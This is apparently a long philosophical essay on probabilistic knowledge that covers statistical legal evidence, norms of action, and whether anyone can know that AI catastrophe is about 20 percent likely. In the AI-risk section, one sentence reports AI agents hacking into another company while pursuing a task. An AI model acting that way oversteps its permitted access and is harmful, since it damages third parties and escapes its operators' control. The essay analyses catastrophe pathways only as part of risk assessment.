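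Smartt explains that people who try to define legal proof often come close to defining knowledge. They have suggested that proof must be sensitive to the truth, free of luck and reliably safe from error. But the civil standard seemed too low for knowledge, since a court that is only a little more than 0.5 confident that Elwood is liable doesn't know that he is liable. Moss's proposal avoids this problem by requiring the court to know only that he is more than 0.5 likely to be liable, which it can know without knowing that he is liable. "Clear and convincing evidence" requires knowledge of a higher probability, and proof beyond reasonable doubt requires knowledge of a higher one still.

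Moss answers that the court doesn't know that Elwood probably entered without paying, because it hasn't ruled out that he is an exception. He might be someone who always buys a ticket, in which case he probably paid. The attendance figures would be the same either way, so they can't rule this out. Testimony from a witness who saw him climb the fence would be different, because it would be about Elwood and not just the crowd.

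This answer relies on Moss's view that what counts as knowledge depends on which possibilities are relevant, the same view that caused trouble over Thilo's lottery ticket. Moss proposes a rule of consideration, which says that we are often morally required to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics about her group. Since the court must consider that Elwood may be an exception, that possibility is relevant, and the court lacks the knowledge it needs until someone rules the possibility out.

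Easwaran contrasts a case like Elwood's with one about birds. If 90 percent of the birds that make a certain call are yellow, you can know from the call that a bird is probably yellow. But you can't know that a particular person at a rodeo probably stole her seat just from the fact that 90 percent of the crowd stole theirs. The statistics are equally strong, but we owe it to people, and not to birds, to consider that they may differ from their group. On Moss's account, that moral or legal duty determines which partition we should use when we talk about what is probable, and the ordinary conditions on knowledge then determine whether we know it.

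Greco agrees that we should often keep such exceptions in mind, but doubts that the rule explains much. Courts convict people on eyewitness testimony, which is sometimes wrong. Nobody thinks this fails to treat the defendant as an individual, though his case might be an exception to the generalisation that such witnesses are usually right. The rule doesn't explain why we must consider exceptions in Elwood's case but may ignore them in the eyewitness case, so it doesn't help much with cases we are unsure about.

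Eleonora Cresto discusses one such case, predictions by computer, in *Knowledge, algorithmic predictions, and action* (2024). Suppose a program estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 0.6 because 60 percent of people with his age and record reoffended. This resembles the evidence against Elwood. Now suppose the program also uses his letters, his conduct in prison and his answers in an interview. Its estimate still comes from what similar people did, yet a parole officer who weighed the same things would seem to be judging him as an individual. Anyone applying the rule of consideration here has to say how much detail is enough.

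Greco has two further doubts. First, Moss allows that the truth of "the court knows he is probably liable" depends on context, so there should be contexts in which someone can truly say it on statistical evidence alone. Moss needs moral requirements to exclude these contexts. Second, such requirements don't cover every use Moss makes of her account. For example, she defends L. A. Paul's claim that we can't rationally decide to undergo certain high-stakes experiences that would transform us. According to Moss, someone thinking about having a child can learn how other parents felt and still not know how she herself will probably feel. It is hard to see what moral duty would stop this person from applying the statistics to herself.

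### What should the court think of Elwood?

Even if the court shouldn't find against Elwood, it can't lower its credences so far that it thinks no one in the crowd is probably guilty. It knows that 600 of the 1,000 people entered without paying. The expected number of people who didn't pay is the sum of the probabilities the court gives each person, so if none of these were above 0.5, the expected number would be at most 500.

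Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, argue more generally against moral encroachment, the view that morality affects which opinions are appropriate by the standards of knowledge and justification. They use structural principles about belief and justification to argue that moral demands on belief can't fully agree with epistemic ones. The sum over the crowd is a simple example of how structural constraints can make a demand that seems fair to each person impossible to meet for all of them together.

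Moss can avoid this result by saying that a credence of 0.6 in Elwood's guilt isn't knowledge, without saying that the court's credence should be 0.5 or less. But she also thinks that your credences *should* be knowledge, so the court still needs a permissible opinion about him. That opinion could be an imprecise credence, represented by the set of all probability measures on which exactly 600 people didn't pay, whoever they were. The probabilities for Elwood and everyone else would then each range from 0 to 1, while every measure in the set gave the right total. This is coherent, but it leaves the court with no view about how likely Elwood is to have paid, which many people will find harder to accept than a 0.6 that the court isn't allowed to use.

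Another explanation of Elwood's case doesn't involve knowledge. If the 60 percent figure were enough, the organisers could sue each of the 1,000 people and win every case, including those against the 400 who paid. A legal system might refuse such evidence because, if it were accepted, paying for a ticket wouldn't protect anyone from being sued. Someone who thinks this is the real reason can accept that 0.6 is a perfectly good credence and say that courts, unlike people deciding whether to carry an umbrella, must consider more than how likely they are to be right.

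The factivity of knowledge causes a different problem for Moss's standard. As with Lucy's ticket, someone who learns the outcome may have to deny that others knew how likely it was. Smartt raises the same difficulty with a person who becomes omniscient. Suppose two honest witnesses mistake Elwood for his twin, and the court becomes 0.95 confident that he didn't pay. Elwood remembers paying, so he must deny that the court knows he probably didn't. If legal proof requires knowledge, he should say that nobody has proved the case against him. But it is also natural to say that the organisers proved their case by the proper standard and the court still got it wrong. A standard based on justified credence makes that easier to say, though some writers think that legal proof requires truth.

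### Is a justified credence enough?

In *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, Weatherson considers the principle that if you know something, you are justified in using it as a premise when you decide what to do. He finds it just as plausible that you are justified in using anything you justifiably believe as a premise. Brown, Clayton Littlejohn and Ram Neta have also criticised the idea that action requires knowledge. Their criticisms concern full belief, but we can extend them to credences by saying that you may act on a credence if it is justified, whether or not it is knowledge. Subjective Bayesians require even less, since they think you should do whatever has the best expected outcome by your own credences, which only have to be coherent.

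The subjective Bayesian view seems too permissive about when someone acts *well*. If you are 0.9 confident of heads because of a hunch and stake your savings on it, you are acting in line with your credences, but we would normally criticise you for relying on them. Requiring credences to be justified solves this problem.

It is harder to say what more we should want. The biologist with the lucky sample and her colleague, whose assistants are all honest, are both 0.8 confident that the next fly will have long wings. If someone offers each of them an even bet that it will, then under the knowledge norm only the colleague can treat this probability as a reason to accept. But the biologist can't tell her situation from her colleague's, and it would be bizarre for her to refuse.

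Defenders of the norm usually say that people like the biologist break it but have a good excuse. That seems too grudging, because an excuse is for someone who should have done something else, and no other choice would have been more sensible given the information she had. Still, a technician who knew about the assistants could reasonably tell her, "You shouldn't bet on that, because you don't know how likely it is." We use "should" to assess both how someone reasoned and whether she was in a position to rely on her conclusion. The examples don't show that only one of these uses expresses the real norm of action.

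### Explaining what people do

Pavese argues that probabilistic knowledge helps explain how people succeed in doing things intentionally. The knowledge norm, by contrast, is about which actions are proper, and someone can break it and still act intentionally.

Pavese's argument starts with an example from John Gibbons. Bobby plants a bomb in his uncle's house and presses a button to set it off. A government satellite built to prevent bombings intercepts his signal and sends the uncle a warning, but the warning happens to be on a frequency that detonates the bomb. Bobby meant to kill his uncle and did, but he didn't kill him intentionally. In another case, Cindy has good reason to believe that someone has rigged a lottery in her favour. Nobody has, but the ticket she buys happens to win. She didn't win intentionally either. Both had justified true beliefs about how to get what they wanted,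 but Pavese says they lacked knowledge.

She also argues, more theoretically, that a good explanation of an event should still work if circumstances had been slightly different. If you get a drink because you believe there is a bottle in the fridge, but you could easily have been wrong, your belief doesn't explain your success very well. Knowledge would explain it better, because knowledge is less fragile than a belief that is true by luck.

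But people often succeed intentionally when they aren't sure that they can. In a case from Kieran Setiya, a woman's arm was paralysed for some time and has now healed, though she doesn't fully believe this. When she tries to clench her fist, she does. Pavese answers that the woman has some confidence that she will succeed, and that this credence can be knowledge. Likewise, two basketball players with the same record and the same evidence can both score intentionally, even if one is slightly less sure of scoring. Pavese proposes that when you intentionally succeed at something, there is some method that you know is likely enough to work for you. How likely it must be depends on the task. A batter who misses 19 times out of 20 can still hit the ball intentionally on the twentieth.

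That flexibility makes the proposal plausible for batters, but knowing that success is sufficiently likely can't be all that makes an action intentional, and Pavese claims only that it is necessary. Someone who bets on a single number at roulette has about one chance in 37, and if he wins, he hasn't won intentionally. A very weak batter who connects once in 40 attempts can still hit the ball intentionally. Both may know exactly how likely they are to succeed, and the roulette player's chance is better, but only the batter has a skill that brings the success about.

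Pavese raises two worries of her own. First, knowledge has to be safe to give a robust explanation, which brings back the question of what safety means for a credence. Second, if the batter knows only that he is sufficiently likely to hit the ball, his knowledge may explain why a hit was likely without explaining why he hit it. This would weaken the approach, because its original attraction was that it explained successes and not just attempts. Pavese leaves open whether the approach can avoid this problem.

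### When you know only a range

Often you know only that a probability lies somewhere in a range, and sometimes that is enough to act on. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 10. Without it, your expected loss is ten times the probability of the loss, so the precaution is worth taking if that probability is above 0.1. If you know that the probability is at least 0.15, the precaution is worth taking, and you don't need to know whether the figure is 0.15, 0.2 or 0.6. If you know that it is at most 0.08, the precaution isn't worth taking. But if you know only that it is at least 0.05, you can't tell whether the precaution is worth taking.

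A forecaster who knows that the probability is between 15 and 25 percent can therefore decide whether to take the precaution. On Williamson's view, the narrowest range she knows that she knows might be 10 to 30 percent, which wouldn't quite be enough, since at exactly 10 percent the precaution only breaks even. But the norm requires only that she know the narrower range, not that she know she knows it.

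Now suppose that you know only that the probability is between 0.05 and 0.13. Going without the precaution has an expected loss of somewhere between 0.5 and 1.3, and taking it costs 1. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for choices like this, and they give different advice:

| Rule | What it compares | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the worst expected loss | 1 with the precaution, 1.3 without | Take it |
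| Give both ends of the range equal weight | 1 with the precaution, 0.9 without | Don't |
| Minimise the most you could regret | 0.5 with the precaution, 0.3 without | Don't |
| Choose anything that is best somewhere in the range | Each option is best for some probabilities | Either |

"Regret" is the gap between your option's expected loss and that of the better option. If you take the precaution and the probability is 0.05, you lose 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5, so your regret is 0.5. If you don't take it and the probability is 0.13, you accept an expected loss of 1.3 to avoid losing 1, so your regret is 0.3. In a simple choice like this one, minimising regret always leads to the same choice as giving both ends of the range equal weight.

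The cautious rule at the top is appealing when a mistake would be terrible, but its recommendation doesn't depend on the rest of the range. It would recommend the precaution even if you knew only that the probability was between 0 and 0.11. The permissive rule at the bottom avoids this because it leaves the choice open, but that makes it little help to someone who wants advice.

Both rules also have trouble with a pair of bets that Adam Elga describes. Your range for the claim in the historian's sealed envelope might run from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone offers you a bet that loses £10 if the claim is true and wins £15 if it is false. Then she offers you another that wins £15 if the claim is true and loses £10 if it is false. Together the bets guarantee you £5. But your range allows a 0.9 probability of losing either one, which would give that bet an expected value of −£7.50. The cautious rule therefore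 tells you to refuse each bet when you consider it alone, and the permissive rule lets you refuse it. Elga concluded that rational credences must be precise. Moss defended imprecise credences against objections of this kind in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015), arguing that our intuitions about choices made at different times are more complicated than the objections assume.

The knowledge norm doesn't determine which of these rules to use, so someone who accepts it needs a further theory for unsettled cases. Someone who requires only justified credence may not need one. If your evidence justifies a credence of exactly 0.11, she can tell you to take the precaution, even though you know only that the probability is between 0.05 and 0.13. That is a practical advantage, but if your evidence justifies only a range, she has to choose among the same rules and apply them to that range instead of the range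 you know.

Everyone can compare how further research would affect the choice. Raising the floor from 0.05 to 0.11 would settle it in favour of the precaution, and lowering the ceiling from 0.13 to 0.09 would settle it against. Narrowing the range to between 0.08 and 0.12 would double its precision but leave the choice unsettled.

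## Could anyone know that AI catastrophe is about 20 percent likely?

"AI catastrophe" can mean very different outcomes, so two people who give different probabilities for it may not disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period by 2050. Either number could be reported as the chance of "AI catastrophe", but they don't conflict, because an event can meet the first threshold without meeting the second.

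*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead uses thresholds for catastrophe such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In that paper, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of doing this much harm within five years if people carried on as usual. Extinction would require far more harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even the collapse of civilisation wouldn't be enough to cause it, because people live in many different places and some could adapt. Most surveys of existential risk therefore ask about a broader category that also includes people surviving but permanently losing control of their future.

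The probability also depends on the time period and on what one assumes. Assuming rapid progress, the institute's median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10 percent of people at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Assuming slow progress, the 2100 figure was 2 percent. Someone might be 80 percent confident that people will build superhuman AI, and 25 percent confident of catastrophe if they do. Ignoring other routes to catastrophe, she can say "25 percent" if she takes it for granted that they will build it, and "20 percent" if she doesn't.

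The claim that AI catastrophe is about 20 percent likely is definite enough to assess if it means that AI has a 15 to 25 percent chance of causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, before 2100. This probability isn't conditional on anyone building superhuman AI.

### Published estimates

In November 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, while others thought it was low. A third group said people know far too little to make an estimate.

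Two months earlier, Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. His estimate appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". But International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

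Some of the most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its latest survey, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that the group invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues and analysed responses from 1,580 of them. Respondents put the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent.

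The mean is close to 20 percent, but a typical researcher may not think the risk is that high, because a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot without changing the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more.

Older estimates also include figures near 20 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question in the group's 2023 survey got a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran that survey, found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

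Also in 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 percent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25 percent chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both remarks. Neither remark includes a date for the catastrophe, and something could go catastrophically wrong for civilisation without killing everyone or leaving them permanently powerless.

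### A tournament that was meant to produce agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 to get better estimates. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in four stages and debated them. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the tournament's estimates of risks by 2100. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 20 percent and of human extinction from any cause at 6 percent. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent among the experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The 20 percent figure therefore covers catastrophes of every kind, including nuclear wars and pandemics, and not only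 those caused by AI.

The organisers expected the groups to learn from each other, since the experts knew the subjects and the superforecasters had good records. But as Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* explains, they mostly failed to converge. The institute later brought together a smaller group of people who were either concerned about AI or sceptical of the danger. The two sides began about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe, and neither moved much. They also looked for near-term events that might bring them closer, but one of the best they found would close the gap by only about one point on average.

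The sceptics and the concerned group agreed more about the likelihood of a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent, and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Their dispute seems to have been partly about how soon AI would do severe harm and how severe it would be.

The tournament's early questions haven't shown whom to trust, since accuracy on them had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk.

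### Does the evidence support 20 percent?

If catastrophe is between 15 and 25 percent likely, then by factivity nobody can know that it is only 1 percent likely. Researchers' answers differ so widely that most of them must lack knowledge of the right figure, whatever it is. When AI Impacts combined three versions of its question, 49 percent of researchers gave a figure below 10 percent, 25 percent gave a figure from 10 percent to just under 25 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. Whichever range contains the right figure, at least half of the researchers gave an answer outside it.

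Disagreement doesn't show that nobody knows how likely AI catastrophe is, since a minority may have better evidence or may have thought about the question more carefully. Even if, as Hanania concludes, the field can't agree on anything, we still need to look at the evidence.

Past deaths caused by AI don't help much in estimating the risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal says that there are too few to establish a trend, and that any trend would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction. Such a trend would also describe today's technology, while people are worried about systems that don't exist yet.

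In July 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company while trying to solve a problem. This is some evidence that AI systems will do dangerous things nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence about whether people could stop a more capable system.

Even if we knew how strong such evidence was, we would still need a starting probability. If an incident doubles the odds of catastrophe, someone who started at 1 percent should move to about 2 percent, someone at 10 percent to about 18 percent, and someone at 20 percent to about 33 percent. All three would be responding correctly to the incident, but it wouldn't show whose starting probability was right.

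People can also divide the argument into steps. For example, catastrophe might require that somebody builds AI more capable than people, that it pursues goals of its own, that these goals conflict with ours, that it gets the chance to act on them, that nobody stops it in time, and that the damage is permanent. If each step has a probability of 0.765 given the earlier ones, the probability of all six is 0.765⁶, or about 20 percent.

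This makes it easier to see where people disagree, but the total is sensitive to small errors. It falls to 13 percent if every step is 5 percentage points less likely than estimated, and rises to 29 percent if every step is 5 points more likely. Both totals are outside the range from 15 to 25 percent, and nobody can estimate most of these steps to within 5 points. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but someone who is too pessimistic about one step may well be too pessimistic about the others.

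In 2022, Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* used a model that combined conditional probabilities, and gave a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates allowed for several orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the inputs, and found that the risk was more likely than not below 3 percent. He also argued that averages are misleading when the inputs are this uncertain.

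But someone can think the risk is probably tiny and still be required to have a fairly high credence in catastrophe. Suppose she is 90 percent confident that the right model gives a risk of 1 percent, and 10 percent confident that it gives 60 percent. Her credence in catastrophe should be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 6.9 percent. She may know that the right model probably gives a small risk, but she shouldn't bet as if the risk were 1 percent.

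### How easily could the answer have been different?

A person who thinks AI catastrophe is 20 percent likely could be right by luck. This is a concern partly because researchers' answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. When AI Impacts asked some researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task would need another 56 years before they could do every job. Portfolio says the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and wording may contribute to it.

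Those questions were about dates, but people whose date estimates can shift by decades with the wording may not have stable estimates of the risk either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also warns that surveys can include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

People's estimates also seem to depend on the people around them. At the Harvard event, the audience's mean estimate before anyone spoke was 50.5 percent, though its question differed slightly from the one researchers had answered. Among 59 people at a February 2026 meeting for leaders in AI safety and related work, the median was 25 percent. A student who gets her estimate by talking to the people around her might reach 20 percent in one laboratory and 1 percent in another, even if she would be equally careful in both. If she reaches 20 percent and that is right, she is lucky in the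 same way as the biologist who happened to ask her only honest assistant.

People who study AI safety give higher figures, and some of them may do so because they know more about the subject. But people who already expect a disaster are also more likely to study it, so we can't tell from the group's high figure whether its members learned that the risk was high or joined because they already thought so.

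The 15 to 25 percent range leaves little room for error. The AI Impacts median doubled from 5 percent to 10 percent between the 2023 survey and the one in December 2024. Some researchers may have had good reason to change their minds, since AI improved in that time. But to know that the probability is in such a narrow range, a person needs a method that wouldn't easily have given an estimate outside it, and neither the surveys nor the step-by-step arguments seem to provide one.

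A forecaster might still have a reliable method that nobody has been able to check. But in the tournament, forecasters with similar short-term records gave very different figures for 2100, so a good short-term record can't be enough to make someone reliable about AI catastrophe.

### Can you learn the figure from experts?

Most people who repeat a figure for AI risk got it from someone else. They can learn that the risk is about 20 percent only if their source knows it. If Moss is right that people should assert only what they know, Bengio and Amodei should have given their figures only if they knew them. Hinton was more careful. He said only that 10 percent was not unreasonable, and he denied that anyone knows how to estimate the risk. A listener can't learn from him that extinction within a decade is 10 percent likely, though she might learn that it isn't absurdly unlikely.

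Estimates also change as people repeat them. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, described the median answer in the AI Impacts survey as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question also covered disempowerment, so some of the 10 percent might be for outcomes in which people survive. In the summary above its article, the Los Angeles Times changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade". Someone who trusts either version believes a claim the original source didn't make.

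Widespread agreement can be misleading too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their figure of 10 percent matches the latest median among human researchers. But language models learn from text that people have written, and many people have written about these surveys, so the models might have said 10 percent whether or not it was right. They may agree only because they learned from the same sources.

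### Are such numbers fit for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't rely on these estimates. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describes how speculation gets "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They accept that existential risks are necessarily somewhat speculative, since clear evidence of one may come too late, but they object to treating probabilities based on speculation as evidence.

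In a reply the same year, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, describes their argument as being about long-run, unique or rare events in systems that aren't purely physical. An asteroid strike is rare too, but astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested laws. Nobody has comparable laws for how companies, governments and future AI systems will behave, yet readers can't tell from a figure like "20 percent" whether it was calculated from such laws or based on a hunch.

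Little seems to have changed on this point since 2024. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) says there is still little empirical evidence for assessing catastrophic risk from AI, and proposes that policymakers use other tools for uncertainty alongside probabilities. His position seems more moderate than ignoring experts' subjective estimates, since he allows that they may be the best evidence available.

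Hickman defends probabilities as a way to hold forecasters to account, because we can see who has been accurate about AI progress, and recommends using them alongside scenario planning. Accountability is a good reason to ask for probabilities about the next two years. It is a weaker reason to ask for a probability of extinction, since nobody would be around to check the forecasts if it happened.

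A better argument for probabilities is that governments can't avoid judging how likely things are. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say governments must prioritise, and that they don't worry much about an alien invasion. A government that spends money on AI safety and nothing on defence against aliens presumably thinks AI catastrophe is more likely, or easier to prevent. If it refuses to discuss probabilities, it will still make such judgments, but they will be harder for others to criticise.

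Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still reject the figure of 20 percent. On Moss's account, a minister can know that AI catastrophe is more likely than an alien invasion without having a number for either. Their argument is strong against exact figures, but it doesn't rule out knowing something less precise about how likely AI catastrophe is.

They favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist. But if nobody can estimate the risk, we can't be sure that stricter policies are unnecessary. A minister who rejects a costly restriction because the estimates are unreliable is still judging that the risk isn't high enough to justify it.

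### What the rival accounts say about 20 percent

On Moss's account, a credence of 0.2 in AI catastrophe could be knowledge. But the surveys suggest that almost everyone who now has such a credence could easily have had a very different one on much the same evidence. If so, they don't know that the risk is about 20 percent, even if it is. Someone might have an unusually good argument that makes her an exception, but we can't identify her from the published estimates.

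The evidential account leads to a similar verdict. On this account, the question is whether our evidence supports catastrophe to a degree of about 0.2. If there is no correct prior, there may be no such degree to know. If there is one, at most one of the people who started at 1, 10 and 20 percent before the same incident had it, and none of them seems able to show the others who did. Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk therefore seems to describe the problem accurately.

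An accuracy-first philosopher can assess credences without asking whether they are knowledge. Someone who uses the Brier score to choose between credences of 0.2 and 0.01 should expect the one closer to her own credence to score better. So Bengio should choose 0.2, and the median superforecaster should choose 0.01. We can still criticise either of them for being incoherent or for using a method that did badly on other questions. But accuracy gives neither of them a reason to adopt the other's view before the outcome is known, and it doesn't explain why a 20 percent credence reached by luck would be worse than a well-founded one.

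### More than 1 percent

The claim that AI catastrophe is more than 1 percent likely is a much better candidate for knowledge than the claim that it is about 20 percent likely. You believe it whether your credence in catastrophe is 2, 20 or 80 percent. If your credence is 20 percent and your method could easily have given you one ten times lower, you would still have been at 2 percent, which is above 1 percent.

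The six-step argument also supports this claim more securely. If five of the steps keep their probability of 0.765, the sixth would have to be less than 4 percent likely to bring the overall probability below 1 percent. If all six are equally likely, each would have to be below about 46 percent. Someone could hold either view, but she would have to change the estimates substantially. Even Bates, whose best estimate is unusually low, ended up slightly above 1 percent.

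Even the weaker claim that the risk is above 1 percent is still open to dispute, since about a quarter of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 1 percent or less. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is less of a problem, because it was for extinction alone and they could consistently have given a higher figure if disempowerment had been included. Anyone who claims to know that the risk is above 1 percent should be able to say where those researchers went wrong, perhaps by pointing to a step that they wrongly treat as nearly impossible. If she can only say that her friends give higher numbers, she doesn't know that it is, because she could easily have had other friends.

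It seems plausible that some people who have studied the arguments know that AI catastrophe is about 20 percent likely. Many more people know that it is likelier than an alien invasion. It is just as useful to ask whether anyone knows an upper bound, such as that catastrophe is less than 90 percent likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that everyone would die if labs built superhuman AI with present methods, so he would reject that bound for the case where they do. But he could accept it for the overall probability of catastrophe if he thinks that governments may stop the labs.

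A risk above 1 percent is enough to justify a good deal of policy. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 800 million people. A 1 percent chance of it means 8 million expected deaths, and a precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would save 800,000 lives in expectation. That would easily justify most spending on safety research and testing new systems. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 percent of researchers wanted more research on AI safety, though only 51 percent thought extinction or disempowerment was at least 10 percent likely.

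More drastic policies need stronger claims about the risk to justify them. Suppose a ban on building superhuman AI would sacrifice so much medicine and wealth that it would be worthwhile only if it prevented a risk of at least 10 percent. Knowing that the risk is between 15 and 25 percent would then be enough to justify the ban, provided that it worked, but knowing only that the risk is above 1 percent wouldn't settle whether to impose it.

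That last condition requires separate knowledge. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the risk of a deadly AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progresses rapidly and 2 percent if it progresses slowly. These forecasts don't show that a law to slow AI down would reduce the risk by 8 points. Progress might be slow because AI turns out to be hard to improve, in which case nobody would have a dangerous system, whereas a law might slow only the companies that obey it.
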